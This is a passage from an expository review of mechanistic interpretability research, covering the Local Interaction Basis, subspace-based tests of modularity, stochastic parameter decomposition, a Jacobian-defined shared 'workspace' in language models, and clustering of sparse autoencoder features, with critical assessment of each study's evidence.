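Here H subtracts the mean, U rotates to the principal components and D contains their variances. The plus sign means that the method inverts only the non-zero entries. V rotates to the singular vectors, and Λ contains the squared singular values.

The method whitens the activations before the second rotation so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. Any further rotation then keeps them uncorrelated, so the method can align them with the Jacobian without undoing the PCA. The final scaling orders features by how much they affect later layers instead of how much they vary, so a high-variance direction gets no weight if those layers don't use it.

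Step 4 requires the next layer's basis, so the procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards. Because no layer follows the last one, the method only centres its activations and rotates them to their principal components.

If a and b in the example are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the Jacobian from the rotated neurons has singular vectors that point along a and b, with singular values of 3 and 1. The method therefore recovers the two computations. It finds the same basis, apart from flipped axes, after any invertible linear change of the starting coordinates, unless two directions have exactly the same importance.

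But this example is easy because the layer is linear. Every matrix has singular vectors, so the method would make even a random linear layer look like a set of separate one-to-one connections. A nonlinear layer is a harder test because its Jacobian changes with the input, and a single basis has to suit every input. The team's proof that interactions become one-to-one covers only linear layers. For other layers, they describe the stacked matrix as a guess at the best basis.

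The theory paper proposed an earlier version, the global interaction basis, which uses the Jacobian to the network's final layer instead of to the next layer. It approximates the second derivatives of the loss by combining one matrix of activations and one of gradients for each layer. This assumes that activations and gradients vary independently and that each free direction lies mostly within one layer. *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that these are the matrices used in K-FAC, an existing approximation, and that the basis removes degeneracies from activations and gradients but not those from synchronised neurons. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the global version needed 131 and 82 edges across the attention and MLP layers, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version. The team chose the local version because it takes less compute.

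### From directions to an interaction graph

A new basis gives the nodes of a graph, but the edges also need a definition. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, which divide a feature's value among the features that feed into it. For feature j in one layer and feature i in the next, the attribution on input x is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂z_j (α f(x)) dα,

where F_i computes feature i from the whole of the earlier layer, and z_j is the jth input to that function. The formula scales all the earlier activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by feature j's activation. If the next feature is ReLU(2a − b), with a = 3 and b = 1, then a contributes 6 and b contributes −1. Together they account for the feature's value of 5.

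The edge weight E_ij is the square root of the average of A_ij(x)² over the data. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. In transformers, the calculation first sums the effects from different token positions. Unlike the edge weights in Filan and colleagues' graphs, these measure what happens on actual inputs.

To test whether the edge from feature j to feature i matters, the team removes that edge alone. They compute feature i with feature j set to zero, compute the other features in the next layer normally, and pass the combined result through the rest of the network. They then sort the edges by size and search for the largest number they can remove, starting with the smallest, without losing much performance. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions. Because the procedure removes edges strictly in order of size, it may overestimate how many the network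 needs if a large edge is unimportant.

Finally, the team looks for modules with the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a division with a high modularity score Q. They first replace each edge weight with log(E_ij/ε), where ε is now the smallest edge needed to keep the network accurate. The logarithm comes from the estimate of how connections remove degrees of freedom. They would prefer to measure the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects two groups, but this takes too much computation, so they treat the clustering as a first proof of concept.

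### Four tests

Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on two small networks trained on simple tasks and on two language models, Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. They compared it with plain principal components, which don't use the Jacobian. The table shows how many edges the new basis needed compared with this baseline.

| Network | Performance to preserve | Edges needed, compared with principal components |
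|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 5 transformers | Accuracy above 99.9% | Attention: fewer in all 5. MLP: fewer in 3, more in 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 perceptrons | Accuracy within 0.1 points | Fewer in every layer of all 5 |
| Tinystories-1M | Loss increase below 0.1 | Fewer in every attention and MLP layer |
| GPT2-small | Loss increase below 0.1 | Slightly fewer in most MLP layers and some early attention layers |

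The modular-addition networks are one-layer transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They are a useful test because earlier research showed how such networks solve the task. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles, as on a clock face with 113 hours. It does this at several frequencies, which differ in how many times counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle. The calculations for different frequencies should be mostly independent, so a good method should put each frequency in its own module.

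Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the clustering doesn't work reliably. In one network, the clusters mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36, which is encouraging because the frequencies are a check independent of the clustering algorithm. But Bushnaq and colleagues describe this example as cherry-picked from five networks, and they tuned the algorithm's resolution to 0.5 instead of its default of 1. The modules in the other networks were less clear.

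The new basis's features were hardly purer than principal components. Among the top ten features in each layer, the team counted those for which a single frequency explained more than 90% of the variance. Across the five networks, the new basis had 74 and PCA had 68. The whole difference came from one network, where the new basis had 13 and PCA had 5. In the other four combined, PCA was ahead by 63 to 61. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. In the layer between attention and the MLP, a manual count found about 14 apparently irrelevant features with PCA and 3 with the new basis.

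The CIFAR-10 networks gave the clearest gain in sparsity. They had two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. Between the hidden layers, that is less than 1% of roughly 3,600 possible edges. However, these networks classified only 46.6 to 48.4% of images correctly, compared with about 41% for a simple linear method applied to the pixels, so there was relatively little computation to describe.

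In each layer of these networks, the new basis also has one direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spreads over several directions. In the final layer, this direction alone separated the two groups almost as well as the network's full output (0.932 versus 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The animal-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along the direction. To find out whether the rest was a second function or noise, Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along the direction to its average for the correct group, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which they take as support for their interpretation. The increase shows that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. But the intervention also gives the network information about the correct group, so accuracy could rise even if the intervention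 removed a smaller second function.

### What happened in language models

Tinystories-1M, which generates simple stories, has about a million parameters, and GPT2-small has 85 million. In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. Even 5% can be a lot of interactions, about 29,000 if a layer has 768 features on each side. The team also acknowledges that the loss limit is generous. An increase of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability.

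Most features were no easier to interpret than principal components. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained around 97% of their variance, but PCA found similar directions. One feature was most active on the first token of surnames and brand names, with many exceptions. Another responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that didn't explain the examples that activated it moderately. Apart from the effects of position, the team could make little sense of the graph, and they found no evidence of modules in either language model.

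Limited data may partly explain the weak result in GPT2-small. The team calculated its Jacobians from about 512,000 tokens, compared with 10 million for Tinystories-1M, where sparsity increased more consistently. They didn't repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data because even raising the share of removable edges from about 80% to 90% would not have made a fine-grained analysis possible. That decision seems reasonable, but it leaves unknown how much the limited data affected the result.

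### Too few directions for the features

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition is a more basic problem. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their basis can have at most one direction per dimension, so it can't give each feature its own direction. For example, if a two-neuron layer represents three features at 120 degrees to each other, at least one feature must be a mixture of the two basis directions. If those features are also equally common and equally strong, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA doesn't give a unique basis.

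The researchers knew about this possibility when they designed the method. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a summary from the organisation where most of them worked, explains that they left out superposition to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a bet that didn't depend on what others in the field were doing. In their own comparison, they found the features of sparse autoencoders subjectively easier to interpret.

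The limit could be severe. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network of width d can emulate certain sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, or roughly 21,000 for d = 768, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Training may not produce the weights this requires, but the result still makes a basis with 768 directions look like a risky starting point.

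The experiments don't prove that superposition caused the failure, because the team didn't test a version of the method that allows for it. Language models might also have dense interactions in every basis. The absence of modules in these graphs is therefore weak evidence that language models lack modules.

Gradients may still be useful for finding features, despite this failure. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post written at Apollo Research, argues that methods which study a layer's activations in isolation may find patterns in the data instead of the features that the model uses. Suppose the activations distinguish red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Training an SAE on that layer doesn't show whether later layers use "red" and "square" separately or use "red square" as a single feature. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors lists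 joint PCA of activations and gradients among the methods that use information from the wider network.

Some readers objected that researchers can check whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the output, and that "red square" may be a useful description even if the model divides the concept differently. The author agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive. The argument is still a good reason to keep the Jacobian while dropping the limit on the number of features.

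### From directions to whole circuits

Some members of the team then changed what they were trying to find. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack many small networks into a large one so that they share its neurons, as long as only a few of the small networks are active on any given input. The number of small networks that fit grows roughly with the large network's number of parameters, not its number of neurons.

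In this construction, each small network occupies a subspace of the activations, and these subspaces can overlap. A small network need not represent anything as one-dimensional features within its subspace. One of its neurons can also correspond to neurons spread over several layers of the large network. A graph with one node per direction could therefore look tangled even though the large network consists entirely of separate circuits.

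The original mathematics was partly wrong. *Circuits in superposition 2* explains that the errors grew too large over several layers, and gives a revised construction that fixes this. *Rotations in superposition* reports that the revised framework worked in some conditions when tested with hand-coded weights, but those conditions allowed little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Bushnaq and Mendel warn that real networks probably don't work exactly like this and that training may not favour such circuits.

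Bushnaq later argued, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that a model's features need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations. The parameters may be easier to separate. In the packed network, the parameter vector is the sum of one vector for each small network, even though the small networks share neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) takes this approach, looking for parts of the parameters that one can remove on some inputs without changing the output. The interaction basis, by contrast, removes only directions that are irrelevant across the whole dataset.

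## Can a network be modular when no neuron is specialised?

The Local Interaction Basis searches for modules without using any information about what they do. Saha and colleagues make the problem easier by choosing two functions in advance, such as representing what an image shows and representing its artistic style. They then look for directions in a layer's activations that separate the two functions, even if every neuron takes part in both.

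### Three ways to divide a layer

The method applies an invertible matrix Q to a layer's activations h and splits the result, z = Qh, into three blocks of coordinates. One block is for function A, another is for function B, and the residual holds everything else. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by restricting what Q can do:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
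- A rotation can mix neurons, but the directions for A must be at right angles to those for B.
- A general invertible map allows directions at any angle. A limit on its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, restricts how much it can distort the activations.

Each level includes the previous one. For an example that only the last level covers, suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is b. Changing a moves the activations along the first neuron's axis, while changing b moves them along the diagonal, 45 degrees away, so no rotation gives a and b separate coordinates. An invertible map can do this, because subtracting the second activation from the first leaves a. Setting a to zero and mapping back then leaves b's contribution to both neurons unchanged.

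For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts. One readout has to solve task A from the first block alone, and the other has to solve task B from the second. They then ablate one block at every time step and measure the network's own accuracy. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0),

where s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks the ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they should spare. If the targeted drops are 60 and 50 points and the others are 10 and 5, the index is 0.40.

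The training objective doesn't reward selective damage, so the ablation is a fairly independent test. However, Saha and colleagues regularly estimated the selective damage during training and kept the version of Q that scored best, so the test isn't completely independent.

### Recurrent networks with hidden divisions

The first recurrent networks had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks, with an input that indicated the current task. The main comparison was between two tasks: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much during one of these two tasks as during the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

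Ten more tanh networks learned to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The table shows the index for each level.

| What separates the functions | Softplus, pointing and comparing | Tanh, pointing and comparing | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

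Using training to search for a better set of neurons raised the tanh result for pointing and comparing only from 0.00 to 0.08, so changing the directions helps much more than choosing different neurons. The search is imperfect, because the softplus score in the last row is lower than the score in the row above. The true best score can't be lower, since every rotation is an invertible map.

These values are large for an index with a practical maximum of about 0.37. The intact networks reported motion and colour correctly about 87% of the time, and a damaged network can't score much below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers unless it is systematically wrong. In one set of ablations, removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy to 56% on colour but only to 85% on motion.

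Saha and colleagues give good evidence that the method detects a division in the computation and not just in the task signals. The network receives a separate signal for each task, so the pointing and comparing results could arise merely because ablating a block erases one task's signal. But they also tried pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. These tasks have separate signals too, yet the index never exceeded 0.052 for any such pair, even with the most favourable settings.

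Ablating the residual block in the motion and colour networks also lowered accuracy on both tasks, to about 72%. These networks therefore contain two modules and a large shared part that both tasks depend on.

A direction can also carry information without the network depending on it. Saha and colleagues found single directions that explained 77% and 76% of the variance in the strength of the motion and the colour, but ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The useful blocks had about 15 dimensions, so a researcher who tested only the best single direction would have missed the division.

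### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For pretrained models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that share one property. They combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles. Training brings images of the same scene close together in the content block and images in the same style close together in the style block.

They tested the blocks on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest images in each block and counted how many shared its scene or its style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style block's neighbours shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as the content block's neighbours did, and the content block's neighbours shared its scene 5.3 times as often as the style block's did. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The style and content ratios were 7.2 and 2.6 with a rotation, and 1.1 and 1.0 with a permutation.

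Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the five ResNets did not. Both ratios stayed below 1.3 in all of them, even with an invertible map. This failure is useful because it shows that the method doesn't succeed on every network.

For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. The training pairs were paraphrases and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In Pythia-410M, with an invertible map, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the meaning block was a structural match only 6% as often as in the syntax block. Its nearest neighbour in the syntax block was a paraphrase about a third as often as in the meaning block. Paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the separation may come from vocabulary.

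The vision and language experiments measure which inputs are close together, although the abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation". They don't test whether removing the style block leaves object recognition intact, or whether removing the syntax block damages only grammar. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests a natural next step. So far, the vision and language experiments show that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, while the recurrent networks provide causal evidence of separate computations.

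### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible map might impose a division that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps averaged 0.26 in this experiment, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation.

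These controls are necessary but fairly easy to pass. A small random block probably contains little of what either task needs, so removing it does little harm. Shuffled labels correspond to no real property of the images, so the map has nothing to learn. The map's failures on the related tasks and the ResNets are more convincing, because it had real labels there.

An untrained network would be a better control for the image results, but Saha and colleagues don't report one. Colours and textures are already in the pixels, and a network with random weights passes on much of this information. If the method separated style from content equally well in such a network, the separation would come from the images and the learned map, not from the network's training. Style would probably separate better than content in this test. The concern is realistic, since Lepori and colleagues found working subnetworks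 in random networks too.

The same control must be modified for recurrent networks, because an untrained network already fails both tasks, so ablation can't make it much worse. One could freeze random recurrent weights, train only the output weights, and repeat the ablations on any tasks the network learns. A high index would show that the division can arise without training the recurrent connections.

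Like Lepori and colleagues' masks, the method can only test divisions that someone has already thought of. Eleven tasks form 55 pairs, and testing them all still wouldn't show which steps make up each task. It isn't yet known whether the method extends to more than two functions at once.

### Splitting the weights

Finding separate directions shows where a layer holds the information for a function, but not which weights compute it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. In the earlier example, rotating two neurons turned two separate computations into a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. The first has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and triples a, while the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and passes on b unchanged. Removing the second matrix doesn't change the output when b is zero.

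Many other pairs of matrices have the same sum, but with most of them the network would need both matrices for every input. The method therefore looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* uses attribution-based parameter decomposition to pursue these aims. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then runs only the k most important components and trains their output to match the original network's. To keep components simple, it penalises the ranks of their matrices, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. The main drawback is the compute and memory required, because every component is as large as the whole network.

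Stochastic parameter decomposition, a later method from much of the same team, uses fewer computing resources by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so, unlike the Local Interaction Basis, the method can handle superposition.

A second network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, runs the network, and penalises any change in its output. Another penalty keeps the importances low. Using random multipliers is a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together, because two of them might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing even though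 removing only one would.

According to the review of earlier work in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), these methods can recover mechanisms spread over several neurons, heads or layers in toy networks where researchers know the correct answer. They can also recover multidimensional mechanisms and mechanisms in superposition. Another team used the approach to find induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial copying task. These are useful checks, but they don't show that a language model also consists of separate mechanisms.

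### From toy networks to a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues extend the stochastic method in two main ways. Besides choosing multipliers at random, they search for the ones that change the output most. They also penalise subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage any one subcomponent from combining unrelated computations. Some subcomponents still seem to take part in two unrelated computations.

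They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back, into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained active. On average, 205 of the active subcomponents (2.1%) had non-zero importance at each token position.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that was complete when the model had the same loss.

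| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they leave out most of what it learned late in training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though the two models may not be comparable.

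The worst-case test, which searches for harmful multipliers, is less encouraging. Divergence from the original model's predictions, where zero means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore completely change the output. This may happen because the search adds up thousands of tiny effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. Even so, the decomposition doesn't meet its own strict standard that one can remove the unimportant parts in any combination.

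The method also suggests that attention heads may be the wrong units of analysis. Subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads but have specific roles. For example, one responds to some forms of verbs such as "is", and combines with a subcomponent from another matrix to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb.

A full mechanism is usually a group of subcomponents, because one job can involve several matrices. The earlier stochastic method left this grouping implicit. Bushnaq and colleagues introduce a clustering step that repeatedly merges subcomponents to find the shortest description, but they rarely used it because single subcomponents were usually understandable on their own. The decomposition therefore gives promising small units but is still weak evidence for larger modules.

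Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if distinct parts do different things on different inputs. But even if a network uses only a small fraction of its parts on each input, those parts may interact a lot. For example, the 205 subcomponents needed at one position could all depend heavily on one another.

### A shared workspace instead of separate modules

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of large-scale structure in Claude models, a small set of representations that many parts of the model seem to share. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised processes work largely in isolation and exchange selected information through a common hub.

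Like the Local Interaction Basis, their method uses the Jacobian, but it measures effects on the words the model might produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they average over token positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying the matrix that turns final activations into token scores by J_ℓ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Increasing an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output "spider".

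The J-space consists of all activations that are weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It is not a subspace in the usual sense, because the directions outnumber the dimensions and may span the whole residual stream. The J-space is small because only a few directions can be active at once.

The construction guarantees that the directions have some connection to what the model says, so reasoning the model doesn't write out is a better test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

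To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for unspoken concepts by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space explained only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values. This is strong evidence that a small part of the representation has most of the effect on these answers.

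The model hardly uses the J-space for other tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" after the model had read a Spanish passage, it named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one. With the same replacement, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but left sentiment classification almost unchanged.

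The J-space also has three structural properties that the theory would predict. First, it carries meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. An experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries, and didn't rely on the Jacobian, supports the lower boundary. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture, but from about the same depth they switched sharply to one country or the other.

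Second, its capacity is limited. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six remain detectable at any point.

Third, later parts of the model respond unusually strongly to J-space content. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads also copies J-space content between token positions. With these heads removed, the model reported an artificially inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower this rate.

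Processes that share a representation may not all use it equally well. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps, such as "France" for "China", to questions about different properties, including capitals, languages and continents. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers outside the J-space or in directions that don't match single tokens.

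This is coarse structure in that it separates a shared store of concepts from the rest of the model's processing. But a hub that many processes read from and write to is almost the opposite of a module, which should interact little with its surroundings. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. If it did, and if those modules communicated only through the J-space, a short description of the whole model might be possible. The fluent Spanish continuation suggests that such a description would leave out a lot, because the model must carry information about the language outside the J-space.

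## Do learned features form families?

Another way to look for groups is to sort the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into families. An SAE can learn tens of thousands of features for one layer, so grouping them might make the list manageable. But a family helps explain the network only if its features also have related functions.

### Similar directions and shared text

Researchers mainly use two signals to decide which features belong together. One is whether their directions in the dictionary are similar. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two directions a and b,

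cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so even a cosine of 0.3 is unusual.

The other signal is whether the features are active on the same text. Suppose we divide some text into 1,000 blocks and count the blocks in which features A and B are active:

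| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A inactive | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient multiplies the two counts where the features agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) = 52,000 / 81,388 ≈ 0.64.

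If A and B were unrelated, they would share about 8 blocks, and φ would be 0. If they share fewer than that, φ is negative.

A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which A and B are both active or both inactive, can mislead. It is 0.94 here, but it would still be 0.84 if the features were unrelated, because both are usually inactive. Phi can also mislead, because it can be low even when one feature is active only where the other is. If a general feature for Python code is active in 100 blocks, and a feature for Python loops is active in 10 of those and nowhere else, φ is only 0.30. Such pairs are common because larger dictionaries often divide one general feature into several specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting.

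### Lobes for code and English

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two signals agree. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and divided up to 1,024 tokens of each document into blocks of 256. They calculated an affinity for every pair of features based on which features were active in each block. They then grouped the features with spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues applied to weights.

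This clustering didn't use the features' directions. Li and colleagues call the resulting clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they asked for two clusters, one contained features active on code and mathematics, and the other features active on English text. With three, the English cluster mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, including phi, and the lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five.

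Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions. First, they clustered the features again using only cosine similarity, and measured how much one set of clusters reveals about the other. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Phi gave the best agreement in both tests. The results were 954 standard deviations above a baseline of shuffled cluster labels in the first test, and 74 above a baseline of random directions in the second.

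Chance clearly can't explain the agreement, but the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how close the agreement is, as with the n-cuts of large image models.

The lobes are also very broad, with each containing roughly half the dictionary in the two-way split. Two features can share a lobe just because they occur in the same kind of document, so the lobes are reasonable groups by topic. But there is little reason to expect thousands of features for code and mathematics to perform a single function.

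### Smaller shapes and the whole cloud

Li and colleagues also looked for structure among sets of four features. If a model represents "capital of" as a single direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The four points then form a trapezoid, or a parallelogram if the steps also have the same length. Li and colleagues call these shapes crystals. Each relation should produce many parallel steps, so they calculated the difference between every pair of feature directions and grouped the differences with k-means, but this first search found mostly noise.

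They then studied the model's own activations on words with known relations. Most sets of four were still far from forming a parallelogram or trapezoid, apparently because irrelevant properties such as word length also affected the differences. "Switzerland", for instance, is much longer than the other three names. They removed these properties with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary a lot between known groups and little within them. The shapes then became much clearer.

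Some of this improvement is expected, because the method uses the known relations to choose the directions. The result also concerns the model's activations, not the SAE's features. The abstract's claim that the small-scale structure of the features contains crystals is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the shape of the cloud of all feature directions. The variance falls as a power law over the 100 largest principal components, whereas a cloud with no preferred orientation would vary about equally along every axis. At layer 12 the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth component has about a ninth of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24 the exponents are about −0.25, and the hundredth component has about a third of the variance of the first. The decline is much weaker in the model's activations than in the SAE features, so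 the SAE's training may produce some of it. Li and colleagues leave its origin for future work.

### Families in a model of cells

The two signals agree far less in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Its tokens are genes instead of words. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE with 4,608 features on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. He drew an edge between two features if they were active at the same position more often than chance predicts, as measured by pointwise mutual information, log₂[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]. For features A and B in the table above, this is log₂[0.06 / (0.1 × 0.08)], or 2.9.

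The Leiden algorithm divided these graphs into 141 clusters, with 6 to 12 in each layer. Many have clear biological themes. The six in the first layer correspond to the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and the cell's internal skeleton and attachments.

Kendiukhov calls these clusters co-activation modules, but the ablations switched off only one feature at a time. For each of 50 well-annotated features at layer 11, Kendiukhov compared the effect on genes that matched the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 2.36. This is fair evidence that single features have specific effects, but it doesn't show that a cluster works as a unit.

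The features also reveal little about which genes control which others. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested. But the changed features matched the target genes listed in a reference database for only three of 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the count to five, but none of the original three were among them, so the improvement may be noise. The database is incomplete, which could make the model look worse than it is. Still, the model seems to have learned which genes are active together without learning much about what causes their activity, so a family of features with a clear theme can be a poor guide to cause and effect.

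Features in the same cluster had only slightly more similar directions than features in different clusters. The average difference in cosine was 0.075 standard deviations, so a random pair from the same cluster would have a higher cosine than a random pair from different clusters only about 52% of the time. But because each layer has more than ten million pairs, this tiny difference could be dozens of standard deviations from a shuffled baseline.

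Kendiukhov's results may differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because the two studies counted shared activity differently. Li and colleagues counted features as active together if they were active anywhere in the same 256 tokens, while Kendiukhov counted only features active at the same position. Kendiukhov's SAE can use only 32 features at each position, and using two with nearly the same direction would add little. Features that are often active together at one position may therefore have different directions even if they are closely related.

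### Grouping features by the words around them

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) tried a third signal, the pattern of tokens around a feature's activations. The study selected 2,048 features from an SAE for GPT-2 Small and drew a graph for each. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that appear together there at least three times. The comparison between graphs uses how often tokens occur together and ignores which tokens they are, so features that respond to different words can still match.

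They sorted the features into ten clusters and labelled each feature by the main type of its top tokens: symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. Purity is the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster. The table compares the token graphs with two simpler ways of grouping the same features. The middle column covers only clusters in which "letters" is the most common label.

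| Method | Alphabetic purity | Overall purity |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.516 | 0.760 |
| Similar directions | 0.000 | 0.754 |
| Counts of top tokens | 0.749 | 0.854 |

Clustering by direction produced no mainly alphabetic cluster. The token graphs produced one, but only 52% of its 161 features are alphabetic. Putting all the features in a single cluster would also give an overall score of about 0.754, because about 75% of them appear to be symbolic. The token graphs improve on this by only about a dozen features out of 2,048.

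Counting the top tokens works much better, although it has an advantage because the labels come from the same tokens. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues sensibly present the graphs as a complement to simpler methods. Their experiment does show that direction-based clustering can miss a family, but the one it missed is a loose family defined by the characters in its tokens.

### Circles of days and months

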